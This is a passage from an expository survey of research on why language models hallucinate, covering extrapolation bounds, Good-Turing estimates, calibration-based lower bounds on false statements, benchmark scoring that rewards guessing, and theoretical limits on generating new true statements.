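These experiments and those of Aithal and colleagues both involve a gap in the training data. In the number experiment, the gap exists because the true source almost never produces anything there, whereas in the smile experiment it exists because the researchers removed the examples. Filling the first gap is an error and filling the second is a success, but a model has no way to distinguish them from the training data alone. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) likewise points out that mode interpolation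 doesn't always result in hallucination.

### What makes extrapolation work

The same ambiguity is worse beyond the data. Yousefzadeh proves that if a model is flexible enough, infinitely many versions of it agree almost exactly inside the hull of the training data and differ outside it. Fitting the training data therefore can't determine the model's behavior outside the hull, which must also depend on something else, such as the model's form or how it is trained. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes neural networks' poor extrapolation to their weak assumptions about the process behind the data, and *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes that extrapolation depends strongly on a model's structure.

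Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, make this precise for models that predict a number. Let f̂ be the learned function and g any other function that the same type of model could have learned. They prove that

E_out(f̂) ≤ Δ × [E_in(f̂) + E_in(g)] + E_out(g)

E_in is the typical (root-mean-square) error over the training region, and E_out is the largest error over the test region. Δ is the greatest factor by which a disagreement between two functions of this type can grow from the training region to the test region. The bound is small if the learned function is accurate on the training region, Δ is not too large, and some function of this type is close to the truth in both regions.

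Simple curves show how much the second condition matters. Suppose the training points are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the test region runs from −2 to 2. If the model can only learn straight lines, Δ is about 3.6, so a small error in the fit stays fairly small. If it can learn any polynomial of degree 10, Δ is about 460,000, and a tiny error may become enormous. But straight lines can fail the third condition. If the true function is y = x², for example, no straight line is close to it over the whole test region.

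Adcock and colleagues show that stable extrapolation is possible for a class of very smooth functions of many variables. As the number of training points grows, the error shrinks steadily everywhere in the test region, even when that region is larger than the training region by a fixed factor in every direction. Having many variables helps, provided that the function becomes smoother in its later variables. The guarantee covers specially constructed networks, unlike those people normally use, but in experiments more ordinary networks also extrapolated well, including one that learned to solve equations of fluid flow.

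For generators, the closest equivalent is producing new combinations of familiar things. *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a peacock eating ice cream, assuming that no training image shows one. The training images must include peacocks and something else eating ice cream. They would determine what the combination looks like if being a peacock and eating ice cream involved entirely separate features of the image, but both involve the beak. Zhang and colleagues prove that when features overlap in this way, the data don't determine the full range of correct images unless one assumes that the missing combinations are rare in reality.

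A model can still produce some correct images if the shared feature can take a form that fits both requirements. Pictures of chickens eating ice cream would meet this condition, since they show that beaks and ice cream can go together. If every ice cream eater in the data were human, the condition could fail. The proof also assumes that once the features are fixed, the two requirements can be checked separately. Zhang and colleagues built a generator around these assumptions, and in their synthetic tests it came closer to the correct distribution than four alternatives that dropped some of them. For images, they show side-by-side examples in which other generators drew the peacock only touching the ice cream.

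These conditions concern whether the rule that the model learned agrees with the true one in the region where someone uses it, not whether that region is inside the hull. A language model's output can be right outside the hull or wrong inside it. The best models in Mohsenvand's test got new 100-digit sums right because whatever procedure they had learned agreed with addition at that length. "Rome is the capital of France" is false, although it resembles many true sentences about capitals. A small change in a task's rules, such as asking for a sum in base 9, can also make the usual procedure wrong even though the request still looks familiar.

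Saying that a model is right where its rule matches the truth is useful only when there is some reason, before checking the output, to expect a match. Otherwise, it is close to restating what being right means. Smoothness can be such a reason for fluid flow, and a shared beak can be one for the peacock. But many facts follow no rule of this kind. For example, knowing 99 birthdays in a town doesn't reveal the hundredth, whether or not it falls between two of the others in the calendar.

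## Must a model that makes new statements also make false ones?

A model trained on 99 of a town's 100 birthdays can only guess the last one, and it will probably guess wrong. Kalai and Vempala turned this observation into a theorem. If a model has learned how often its source makes each statement, and its training data leave out many such arbitrary facts, it must produce falsehoods at a rate that can be estimated from the data. Das and Srivastava later proved that, under nearly the same premises, almost all of a model's new statements are false. Both proofs hold regardless of how the model works inside, so their relevance to real models depends on whether the premises are realistic.

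### A world of arbitrary facts

Kalai and Vempala start with a large, finite set of plausible statements. A source, such as the web, produces documents that each contain at most one of these statements. A statement is a fact if the source produces it with positive probability, and a hallucination otherwise. The training corpus consists of n independent draws from the source, so it contains no falsehoods.

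Kalai and Vempala's framework has two main assumptions. Sparsity means that falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. One of their examples is a report that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. For each true report like this, there are many false ones with a different person, dish, place or day. Regularity means that, given the corpus, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so the corpus gives no clue as to which ones are. For their main result, they also assume that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency in the source.

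Any statement is either true or false, but unseen statements can be "equally likely" because Kalai and Vempala treat the source itself as a random choice from many possible sources. Many of these sources remain possible after someone reads the corpus, and they differ in which unseen statements are true. The theorems hold for most of them, but a model could still favour the true statements by luck.

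### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the source will be a fact that isn't in the corpus. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a simple method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating it without knowing the source. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of monofacts (facts that occur exactly once) divided by the total number of observations.

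This works because any observation in the corpus can be treated as if it had arrived after all the others. It would have been new only if no other observation contained the same fact, which is what makes it a monofact. The share of observations that are monofacts is therefore the share that would have been new on arrival, and the next observation should be new about equally often.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 observations, of which 200,000 are monofacts. The estimated missing mass is 200,000/1,000,000 = 0.2, so about one in five future statements from the source will be facts that the corpus lacks. Under an error bound that Kalai and Vempala quote, the estimate is within 0.0074 of the true value with at least 99% probability.

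The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of observations, not by the number of different facts. If 200,000 of 1,000,000 observations are monofacts and the other 800,000 repeat 100,000 facts, the monofact rate is 20%, even though two-thirds of the different facts are monofacts.

### The lower bound

Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

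hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3R/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

R is an upper limit on the ratio of facts to falsehoods, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The term with R accounts for the few new statements that happen to be true, and the last term accounts for error in the Good–Turing estimate.

Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the source. The calculation groups statements to which the model gives about the same probability, then replaces each statement's true probability with the average true probability in its group. Miscalibration is the largest gap between the model's probability for any set of statements and that set's probability after averaging. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being good if it gives every statement the same probability, like a weather forecaster who predicts the annual average chance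 of rain every day.

For the corpus above, suppose that δ is 0.01 and that there are at least a million falsehoods for every fact. A perfectly calibrated model then has a hallucination rate of at least 0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.0062 = 0.1935. This is because missing facts make up about 20% of what the source will produce next, so a calibrated model must put at least about 20% of its probability on unseen statements. Nearly all of those statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones.

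A model that only repeats its corpus never hallucinates. It assigns unseen statements a total probability of 0 instead of 0.2, so its miscalibration is at least about 0.2 and the lower bound on its hallucination rate falls to zero or below.

No general lower bound on the hallucination rate could be much higher than the monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that picks a random unseen statement with probability equal to the monofact rate and otherwise picks a random fact from the corpus. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate doesn't exceed the monofact rate.

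The bound also applies separately to each type of fact. If half the reports of people's lunches occur only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. But Kalai and Vempala expect few monofacts among references, because authors' websites, indexes and other papers repeat the details of most publications. The bound therefore doesn't explain why models have so often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may invent some because it lacks the capacity to store all the references in its training corpus.

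### From calibration to innovation

Das and Srivastava show that poor calibration doesn't let a model make new statements without hallucinating, a possibility the bound leaves open because it subtracts miscalibration. They replace calibration with the innovation rate, the total probability that a model gives to statements absent from its corpus, and they don't need the assumption about expected frequencies.

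The easy direction is that hallucination implies innovation. The corpus contains only facts, so any falsehood a model can produce is absent from it and therefore new.

For the other direction, suppose a model gives some probability to an unseen statement y. Let K be the maximum number of facts and |U| the number of unseen statements.

1. By regularity, every unseen statement has the same chance q of being true.
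2. The expected number of true unseen statements is therefore q × |U|.
3. There are at most K facts, so q × |U| ≤ K, and q ≤ K/|U|.
4. The statement y is therefore false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

With 10,000 facts and a billion unseen statements, there is a 99.999% probability that a model able to make new statements could also make a false one. Most language models can make false statements anyway, because they give at least a tiny probability to every string, so it is more useful to know how often they make them.

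Suppose that the innovation rate is 0.1. On average over the possible worlds, at most K/|U| = 0.00001 of this probability goes to true statements, which is 0.000001 in total. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds 100 times its average at most 1% of the time. With probability at least 99%, then, true new statements get no more than 0.0001, which leaves at least 0.0999 for false ones. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ,

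hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

In this example, at least 99.9% of the model's new statements are false, while none of its reproduced statements are. This result strongly fits the common belief about novelty and error, but it follows from the assumptions that the corpus has no errors and that nobody could tell which unseen statements are true. The town with a perfect list of birthdays gave the same result for the same reason.

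Das and Srivastava also prove a weaker bound that holds with higher probability. With probability at least 1 − K/|U|, or 99.999% here, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. If no single unseen statement gets more than 1/(K + 1) of the innovation rate, the K facts together get at most K/(K + 1) of it, and the rest goes to falsehoods. If some statement gets more than 1/(K + 1), that statement is almost certainly false.

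The innovation bound also fills a gap in the earlier theory, because it has no error term that grows with the corpus. Kalai and Vempala's bound has such a term without the assumption about expected frequencies. In the example, with δ = 0.01, their bound would become useless after about 1,000 training statements. This left open the possibility that a large enough corpus could eliminate hallucination even in models that still innovate.

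However, we have to measure the innovation rate before we can use it. Das and Srivastava also derive a minimum innovation rate from the missing mass, but this involves dividing by K + 1. With 10,000 facts, a missing mass of 0.2 guarantees an innovation rate of at least only about 0.00002, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Kalai and Vempala's bound is therefore much better for predicting hallucination from the training data alone, if its extra assumption holds.

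### Experiments with controlled data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on corpora in which they controlled how often each fact occurred. In one set, each corpus contained 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one. Such a model can splice two records that share an item. For example, if two records list the same co-star, the model can combine the actor from one with the film from the other.

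As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so a hallucination rate below the monofact rate is consistent with the bound.

Miao and Kearns then kept the monofact rate fixed and deliberately worsened the models' calibration, using corpora of 5,000 records. Giving extra weight to 312 of the records, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Giving every record the same extra weight had no effect, because the relative frequencies were unchanged.

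They also trained existing language models further on made-up biographies. When the monofact rate was about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut T5-small's hallucination rate by about 40%. Its accuracy at completing facts from a prompt stayed roughly the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. Late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, but early repetition reduced their hallucination by 8% to 10%.

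Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has already learned well. If so, the models probably produced fewer new statements, as Das and Srivastava's theorem suggests, but Miao and Kearns don't report innovation rates. All the models were small and old by current standards, and a model that assigns more probability to repeated facts may output them too often.

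Das and Srivastava measured innovation directly in a similar setup, with 10,000 invented records of people's names, birth dates, degrees, jobs and so on. They trained n-gram models, which generate each item based on the previous n − 1. The innovation and hallucination rates were identical, so every new record was false. They acknowledge that one might have predicted this, since the data had so little structure.

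In their other experiment, the researchers trained n-gram models with n from 2 to 7 on 2,350 short customer reviews, generated text from each model, and compared the innovation rate with a hallucination rate. The two rates rose and fell closely together, even when the researchers did not count a text as new if it was very similar in meaning to a training review.

However, "hallucination" in this experiment meant text that wasn't a plausible review. Four language models were asked "Is the following text a review?", and the researchers judged about 900 texts in much the same way. By this standard, a jumble of words from two reviews is a hallucination, but "The battery lasts a week" is not, even if the battery died in an hour. The researchers also left out texts that were already in the training data, so every hallucination they counted had to be new. The result shows that simple models often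 become incoherent when they depart from their training text, but it isn't evidence about factual error.

### Which new statements do the theorems cover?

Regularity excludes any statement whose truth follows from a learnable rule. Kalai and Vempala give the example 572 < 120523. A model that has learned to compare numbers can get this right without having seen it, so unseen inequalities are not all equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues make the same point with decimals. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic and leave them out, adding that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on them. When the best models in Mohsenvand's test added 100-digit numbers correctly, they made new, true statements that the theorems don't cover.

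Many facts are partly predictable. If somebody eats the same lunch at the same place every day, a model could correctly report a lunch that nobody wrote about. Facts also overlap. If Alexa Wilkins ate at a restaurant last Tuesday, the statement that she has eaten there at least once must be true, even if it is new. Kalai and Vempala discuss both complications and prove a weaker bound that allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others.

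The proofs therefore show that new statements are usually false when nothing in the training data helps to tell the true ones from the false ones, but they don't show this for new statements in general. Birthdays, invented citations and the details of obscure people's lives come close to meeting this condition, while arithmetic and the conclusions of valid arguments don't. Much of what people ask models to write is somewhere in between, and the theorems give no error rate for it.

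The original setting also has no prompts, although people nearly always give a model one. Kalai and Vempala note that prompts can change the result in either direction. The model may not need to invent anything if the prompt already contains the relevant facts, but a prompt requesting the names of the 15 elves of San Salami may have no true answer.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extend the theory to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know". They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and compare generating statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

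Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the source and half are falsehoods chosen at random from all the possible ones. Let there be V possible valid statements and E possible falsehoods. To use a language model as the judge, call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − V/E − δ

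Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source give to statements above the threshold, and no longer a chance of failure. This difference is a mild form of miscalibration.

The judge can make two kinds of error. It may accept a falsehood, which makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If the judge accepts it, the model produces it with probability above 1/E, more than twice its share of the test. The judge may also reject true statements. Suppose the source produces the rejected ones with total probability b, so they make up b/2 of the test. The total probability the model gives to statements below the threshold must be within δ of b. At most V of these statements are true, and each has probability at most 1/E, so true statements account for at most V/E of the total. The rest, at least b − δ − V/E, goes to falsehoods. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

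Grammar and spelling follow patterns, so a model can learn to judge them well and should make few errors in either, but no pattern helps with an unknown birthday. Kalai and colleagues apply the result to questions that each have one correct answer, chosen at random. Their rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

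The theorem itself is a little weaker, because it subtracts terms for the size of the training data and the number of possible answers. For a perfectly calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million training examples, but only 7.7% with one million.

The training data in this version can include any number of "I don't know" answers, but these don't solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often people answer a question about a birthday rather than say they don't know. The people who answered knew the date, but the model answers as often as they did even when it hasn't learned the date.

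A model can also make errors for other reasons. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. V3 was a worse model for this task, perhaps because language models read tokens instead of letters. Its training data was not missing anything essential.

### Does training force a model to hallucinate?

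The bounds apply to calibrated models, and Kalai and colleagues argue that training tends to produce calibration. Pretraining minimises a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to real text. If a model puts too much or too little total probability on the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up reduces the loss. A model that has reached a minimum of this loss, and is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, should therefore have a small δ.

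However, a model can predict text well without hallucinating much. Kalai and Vempala consider a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary language model the other 1%. Its hallucination rate is below 1%, and its loss is at most about 6.6 bits per document higher than the ordinary model's, which is small compared with the information in a long document. The model would be useless, but it shows that the theorems depend on calibration and not just on good prediction.

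Companies also train their models further after pretraining, which can make them less calibrated and less prone to hallucinate. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after further training. Choosing among four options is very different from generating free text, so the result is only indirect evidence about calibration in the theorems' sense.

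Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. They describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it makes a new statement whenever the calculator works out a sum that nobody has written down. This is possible because arithmetic violates the regularity assumption. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues call it a common misconception that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

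### Why guessing pays

Models can abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that further training doesn't teach them to do so whenever they don't know, because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and admitting ignorance has none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the other gave only partial credit.

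"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is three points at t = 0.75. A model that is 80% sure should then answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. If it is only 60% sure, it should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

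In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the scoring rule affects whether a simple safeguard seems worthwhile. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They tried this with four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also removed some correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. But the model's average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost one point. The safeguard also helped when larger penalties were stated in the questions. Without it, all four models had negative scores when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

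This result supports the claim that ordinary scoring favours guessing. It doesn't show how much that incentive contributes to hallucination in released models, because the researchers changed the scoring and the instructions but not the training. A guess about an obscure fact is usually both new and false, so training that rewards guessing would strengthen the link between novelty and error, even in a model that could have identified the questions it couldn't answer.

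## What allows some new statements to be true?

Kalai and Vempala's theorems cover arbitrary facts, such as birthdays or the publication of *The Shining* in 1977 (an example from Uzunoglu and colleagues). They don't cover systematic facts, such as sums, because a model can learn the rules that determine them.

Rules help a model with unseen cases because it can learn them from the cases it has seen. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses English verbs as an example. A model that learns to add "-ed" can turn "jump" into "jumped", but it has to memorise that "go" becomes "went". Otherwise it will apply the rule and produce "goed", so learning rules can also lead to new errors.

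Many new true statements combine a rule with arbitrary facts. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Carla, a model that has stored the wrong father for Carla will probably name the wrong grandmother too.

Rules also compete with arbitrary facts for space. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, consider a model that retains at most C nats of information about its training data (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The model must accept or reject statements, and true arbitrary facts are rare among the plausible alternatives. If it accepts all n true arbitrary facts, then

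share of false statements accepted ≥ exp(−(C − C_rules − C_sample)/n)

C_rules is the minimum information the model needs to recover the rules, and C_sample is the minimum it must use to record which examples were in its training sample. Suppose the model has 50,000 nats for 10,000 facts and uses none of them on the rules or the sample. It then has 5 nats per fact and must accept at least e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the false statements. If the rules take up 10,000 nats, 4 nats per fact remain and the minimum rises to e⁻⁴, or 1.8%.

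Xu and colleagues also trained small language models on invented facts and on conclusions that followed from them. They set the acceptance threshold low enough to admit every true fact, then counted the false arbitrary claims that also passed. At a fixed model size, more false claims passed as the number of rules rose from 16 to 256 to 6,400, although the number of training examples stayed the same. Larger models accepted fewer of them. Learning rules allows a model to produce more new statements that are true, but it may also cause a small model to make more errors about arbitrary facts.

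### A frontier of plausible candidates

Known rules only partly determine the truth of many statements that interest scientists. For example, chemistry makes some untested formulas more plausible than others without settling which will work. The theorems of Kalai and Vempala instead treat all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no room for discoveries.

Uzunoglu and colleagues divide statements into three groups. Observed statements are in the training data or follow from it so clearly that their truth is settled. Frontier statements are unseen, and each has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. All other unseen statements are arbitrary, and almost all are false.

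This division gives an exchange rate between discoveries and false candidates. Let f(s) be the probability that the model outputs a frontier statement s, f(F) the total for the whole frontier, and p(s) the probability that s is true given the training data. The average chance of truth, weighted by how often the model produces each statement, is

γ = Σ f(s) p(s) / f(F)

The expected probability that the model puts on true frontier statements is therefore γ × f(F), and the remaining (1 − γ) × f(F) goes to false ones. Dividing the first by the second gives

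discoveries / false candidates = γ/(1 − γ)

Suppose that every frontier statement has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 of being true. The exchange rate is then between 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so the model produces between about 2.3 and nine false candidates for each discovery. If it spreads its output evenly over three statements with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, γ is 0.2 and there are four false candidates per discovery. The model can improve the rate by favouring the most likely candidates, but it can't exceed 0.43 without more information. If every frontier statement had a probability of 0.5, there would be one false candidate per discovery.

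The exchange rate leaves out arbitrary statements, which a model may also produce. Uzunoglu and colleagues define leakage, ρ, as the share of the model's new output that falls outside the frontier. If we ignore the few arbitrary statements that happen to be true, the share of new statements that are true is (1 − ρ)γ. If ρ = 0.25 and γ = 0.2, 15% of new statements are true. If ρ = 1, nearly all are false, as in the earlier theorems.

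The framework still assumes that the training data contain no errors. Under this assumption, reproduced statements are always true, so new ones must be false more often. The frontier affects only the size of this difference in error rates.

### Why rare facts help discovery

A calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much probability as they have in the true source, and the monofact rate estimates that amount. Since discoveries are unseen statements too, the monofact rate limits them in the same way as it limits hallucinations. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

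expected discovery rate ≤ β × [monofact rate + miscalibration + √(3 ln(3/δ)/n)]

Here n is the number of training documents. The ceiling is roughly the missing mass multiplied by the best chance of truth on the frontier. They also prove a floor, again with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected discovery rate ≥ α(1 − ρ) × [monofact rate − miscalibration − 3R/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)]

R is an upper bound on the ratio of true statements to arbitrary ones. The lower bound is roughly the part of the missing mass that the model places on the frontier, multiplied by the lowest probability that a statement there is true. Both bounds assume that the groups of statements used to measure calibration never mix observed statements with frontier ones.

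The earlier corpus has a million observations and a monofact rate of 0.2. If the model is perfectly calibrated, with δ = 0.01, R = one in a million, ρ = 0.25 and chances of truth between 0.1 and 0.3, the ceiling is 0.3 × 0.204 = 0.061 and the floor is 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.1935 = 0.015. Between 1.5% and 6.1% of the model's statements should then be discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, so the bounds are less useful for calculating a rate than for predicting a trend, which is that models trained on more monofacts will make more discoveries.

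### Crystal formulas and DNA edits

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this on two models with publicly available parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the first task, the model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and the arrangement of the atoms in a crystal, but not which element each atom was. It had to give the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 copy. A chemical system (a set of elements, such as hydrogen and oxygen) counted as a monofact if it occurred in only one training example.

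In the DNA task, the model received a sequence of 200 bases and the desired changes in its regulatory activity in three types of human cell. It had to name the substitution or insertion that produced those changes, including its position and the new bases. The researchers held out test examples at random, because the whole dataset was newer than either model's knowledge cutoff. A sequence counted as a monofact if no other training example overlapped it by more than 150 bases.

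For each task, they built training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each set had 10,000 examples for crystals or 20,000 for DNA, and they drew three versions of each set. A second stage of training used 4,000 more examples with reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, which had access to the answers.

An output counted as a discovery only if it matched the recorded answer exactly. The share of test problems solved rose steadily with the monofact rate in both tasks, for both models and after both stages of training. This was true whether the model had one attempt at each problem or 16. For gpt-oss-20b with 16 attempts, the results on crystals were:

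| Monofact rate | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the atomic arrangement | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without it | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The atomic arrangement made the problems easier, but the gain from monofacts was about the same without it. The other clues also helped. At a monofact rate of 1, the share of problems solved fell from 27.8% to 13.9% when the prompt gave only the chemical elements. This fits the idea of a frontier, since each clue makes some candidates more plausible and others less so.

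### Other explanations for the trend

The experiment's "monofacts" differ slightly from the theorem's. A training set with a monofact rate of zero has several examples from each chemical system, but these may have different formulas. Raising the rate therefore also exposes the model to more combinations of elements, and this variety might explain the discoveries.

To test whether the number of different chemical systems explained the increase in discoveries, Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets that always had 10,000 examples from 5,000 systems. At a monofact rate of 0, each system supplied two examples. At 0.4, the highest rate they tried, 4,000 systems supplied one each and the other 1,000 supplied six each. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate, so the number of systems can't be the whole explanation. However, they ran this control on only one model and one task, and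 only for the first stage of training.

The trend also held when gpt-oss-20b reasoned more at test time. Higher reasoning effort led to more discoveries overall, but the models trained on more monofacts did better at all three settings (low, medium and high).

When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second-stage data three or five times instead of once, discoveries no longer increased with the monofact rate. The extra passes produced more discoveries at low monofact rates, but a single pass produced the most at high ones. Calibration error was roughly constant across monofact rates after one pass, but grew with the monofact rate after three or five. The theory predicts that this growth weakens the link between discoveries and the monofact rate, because miscalibration reduces the lower bound on discoveries.

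The benefit only partly carried over between sciences. Models trained on both crystals and DNA generally discovered more crystal formulas when the DNA data had more monofacts, though not at every step. Models trained only on DNA discovered few crystal formulas, whatever the data's monofact rate.

### Discoveries and hallucinations together

Discoveries and hallucinations both increased with the monofact rate on held-out crystals from the 2024 database, which was also the source of the training data. The theory predicts this, because a model that produces more new statements produces both true and false ones.

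On the 2025 test, between 98% and 99% of outputs were new at every monofact rate, so that share could hardly rise. The models trained on more monofacts made more discoveries and fewer hallucinations on this test. The theorems don't explain why a larger share of the new outputs was correct, because they assume that the training data and the test materials come from a single source. In this test, 72.3% of the materials belonged to chemical systems that the training data lacked.

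"Hallucination" in these counts means any new formula other than the recorded one, which is broader than factual error. When the prompt gave only the chemical elements, 16 attempts produced an average of 13.67 different formulas, at most one of which could count as a discovery. Since the model solved 13.9% of the problems, about 1% of the different formulas counted as discoveries. Some of the others may be valid materials that also meet the request, in which case exact matching undercounts discoveries and makes the exchange rate look worse than it is.

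Some discoveries may also be less new than they appear, because scientists could have described a material before it entered the database. Before the experiment began, both models assigned lower probabilities to the test materials than to the training materials, which makes widespread memorisation less likely but doesn't rule out individual cases.

### Being right without identifying the rule

Uzunoglu and colleagues assume that some unseen statements are more likely than others. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, use no probabilities. In their model, a language is an infinite set of strings, which could be grammatical sentences or true statements. An opponent secretly chooses one language from a possibly infinite list available to the generator. The opponent then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, and must eventually reveal every one.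 After each string, the generator outputs one that the opponent hasn't revealed. The generator gets no feedback, and it succeeds if all its outputs from some point on belong to the chosen language.

A toy version uses numbers instead of sentences. Each language on the list starts at some whole number and goes up in equal steps, such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. If the opponent reveals 7 and 19, the step could be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. In every case, the language also contains 31, 43, 55 and so on. The generator can output these numbers forever without an error, even though it doesn't know which language the opponent chose.

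Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the generator with the convex hull. The generator outputs only numbers that belong to every language consistent with the examples, just as the hull contains the points that belong to every convex set around the data. Someone who knows that the true region is convex can be certain that it includes any new point inside the hull. The hull fails to predict the errors of image classifiers because their categories need not be convex.

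A second toy version allows each language to include any finite set of extra numbers. No unseen number is certain to be in the language, since the numbers revealed so far might all be extras. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's strategy, the generator takes the two largest revealed numbers, i < j, and outputs j + (j − i). Suppose the language is 5, 15, 25, 35 and so on, with 2 and 98 as extras. If the opponent has revealed 2, 5, 15 and 98, the generator outputs 98 + 83 = 181, which is wrong. Once the opponent has also revealed 105 and 125, it outputs 145, which is right. From then on the two largest numbers always come from the regular sequence, so every output is new and true, although the revealed numbers never prove this or show when the errors stopped.

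Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some generator succeeds for every countable collection of languages, meaning one that can be written as a list. At step t, their generator takes the first t languages on the list and discards those that lack a revealed string. It then finds the languages that are contained in every surviving language before them, and outputs an unseen string from the last of these. Any language listed before the true one that doesn't contain all of it will eventually be discarded, because the opponent must reveal a string that the earlier language lacks. After that, the generator always draws from the true language or a smaller one inside it, so its outputs are valid.

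Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem on language generation is consistent with the proof that calibrated models must hallucinate, because their generator doesn't have to match the frequencies in its source and has unlimited examples and computing power. The theorem gives no general limit on how long the generator's errors last, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that a fixed number of examples is enough to end them when the list of candidate languages is finite.

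### Valid but narrow

A generator can be valid while covering very little of the language. In the first toy version, suppose the language is every odd number from 7 upwards. A generator that is given 7 and 19 and continues in steps of 12 is never wrong, but it can reach only a sixth of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method can be much narrower, because it may keep moving to smaller languages. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

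Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether a generator trained on random draws from the true language can achieve both consistency and breadth. They define consistency as never producing anything outside the language, and breadth as being able to produce every string in the language that is missing from the training data. Each condition must hold with probability approaching 1 as the training data grow.

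Suppose the toy list also includes sequences that continue endlessly in both directions, and a generator has seen many consecutive numbers from −5 upwards. Outputting −6 would be an error if the language starts at −5. But if the language contains every whole number, a generator that never goes below its lowest example will miss infinitely many valid numbers. Results published decades earlier by the learning theorists Mark Gold and Dana Angluin imply that no program can always identify the right language in such cases.

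Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for collections with this problem, no generator of a broad type can have both consistency and breadth. A generator with both could produce exactly the unseen strings of the true language. A program could then test whether a string was valid by checking whether the generator could produce it, which would be enough to identify the language. The proof covers any generator that produces text one token at a time, including today's language models. If the training data also include labelled examples of invalid strings, the proof no longer applies, and both goals are achievable for every countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining can play the role of these examples.

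Their definition of breadth is demanding, because a generator fails if it leaves out a single string. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure breadth by density instead. They put the strings of the true language in order and take the share of the first N that the generator ever produces:

density = lim inf (number of the first N strings produced)/N, as N → ∞

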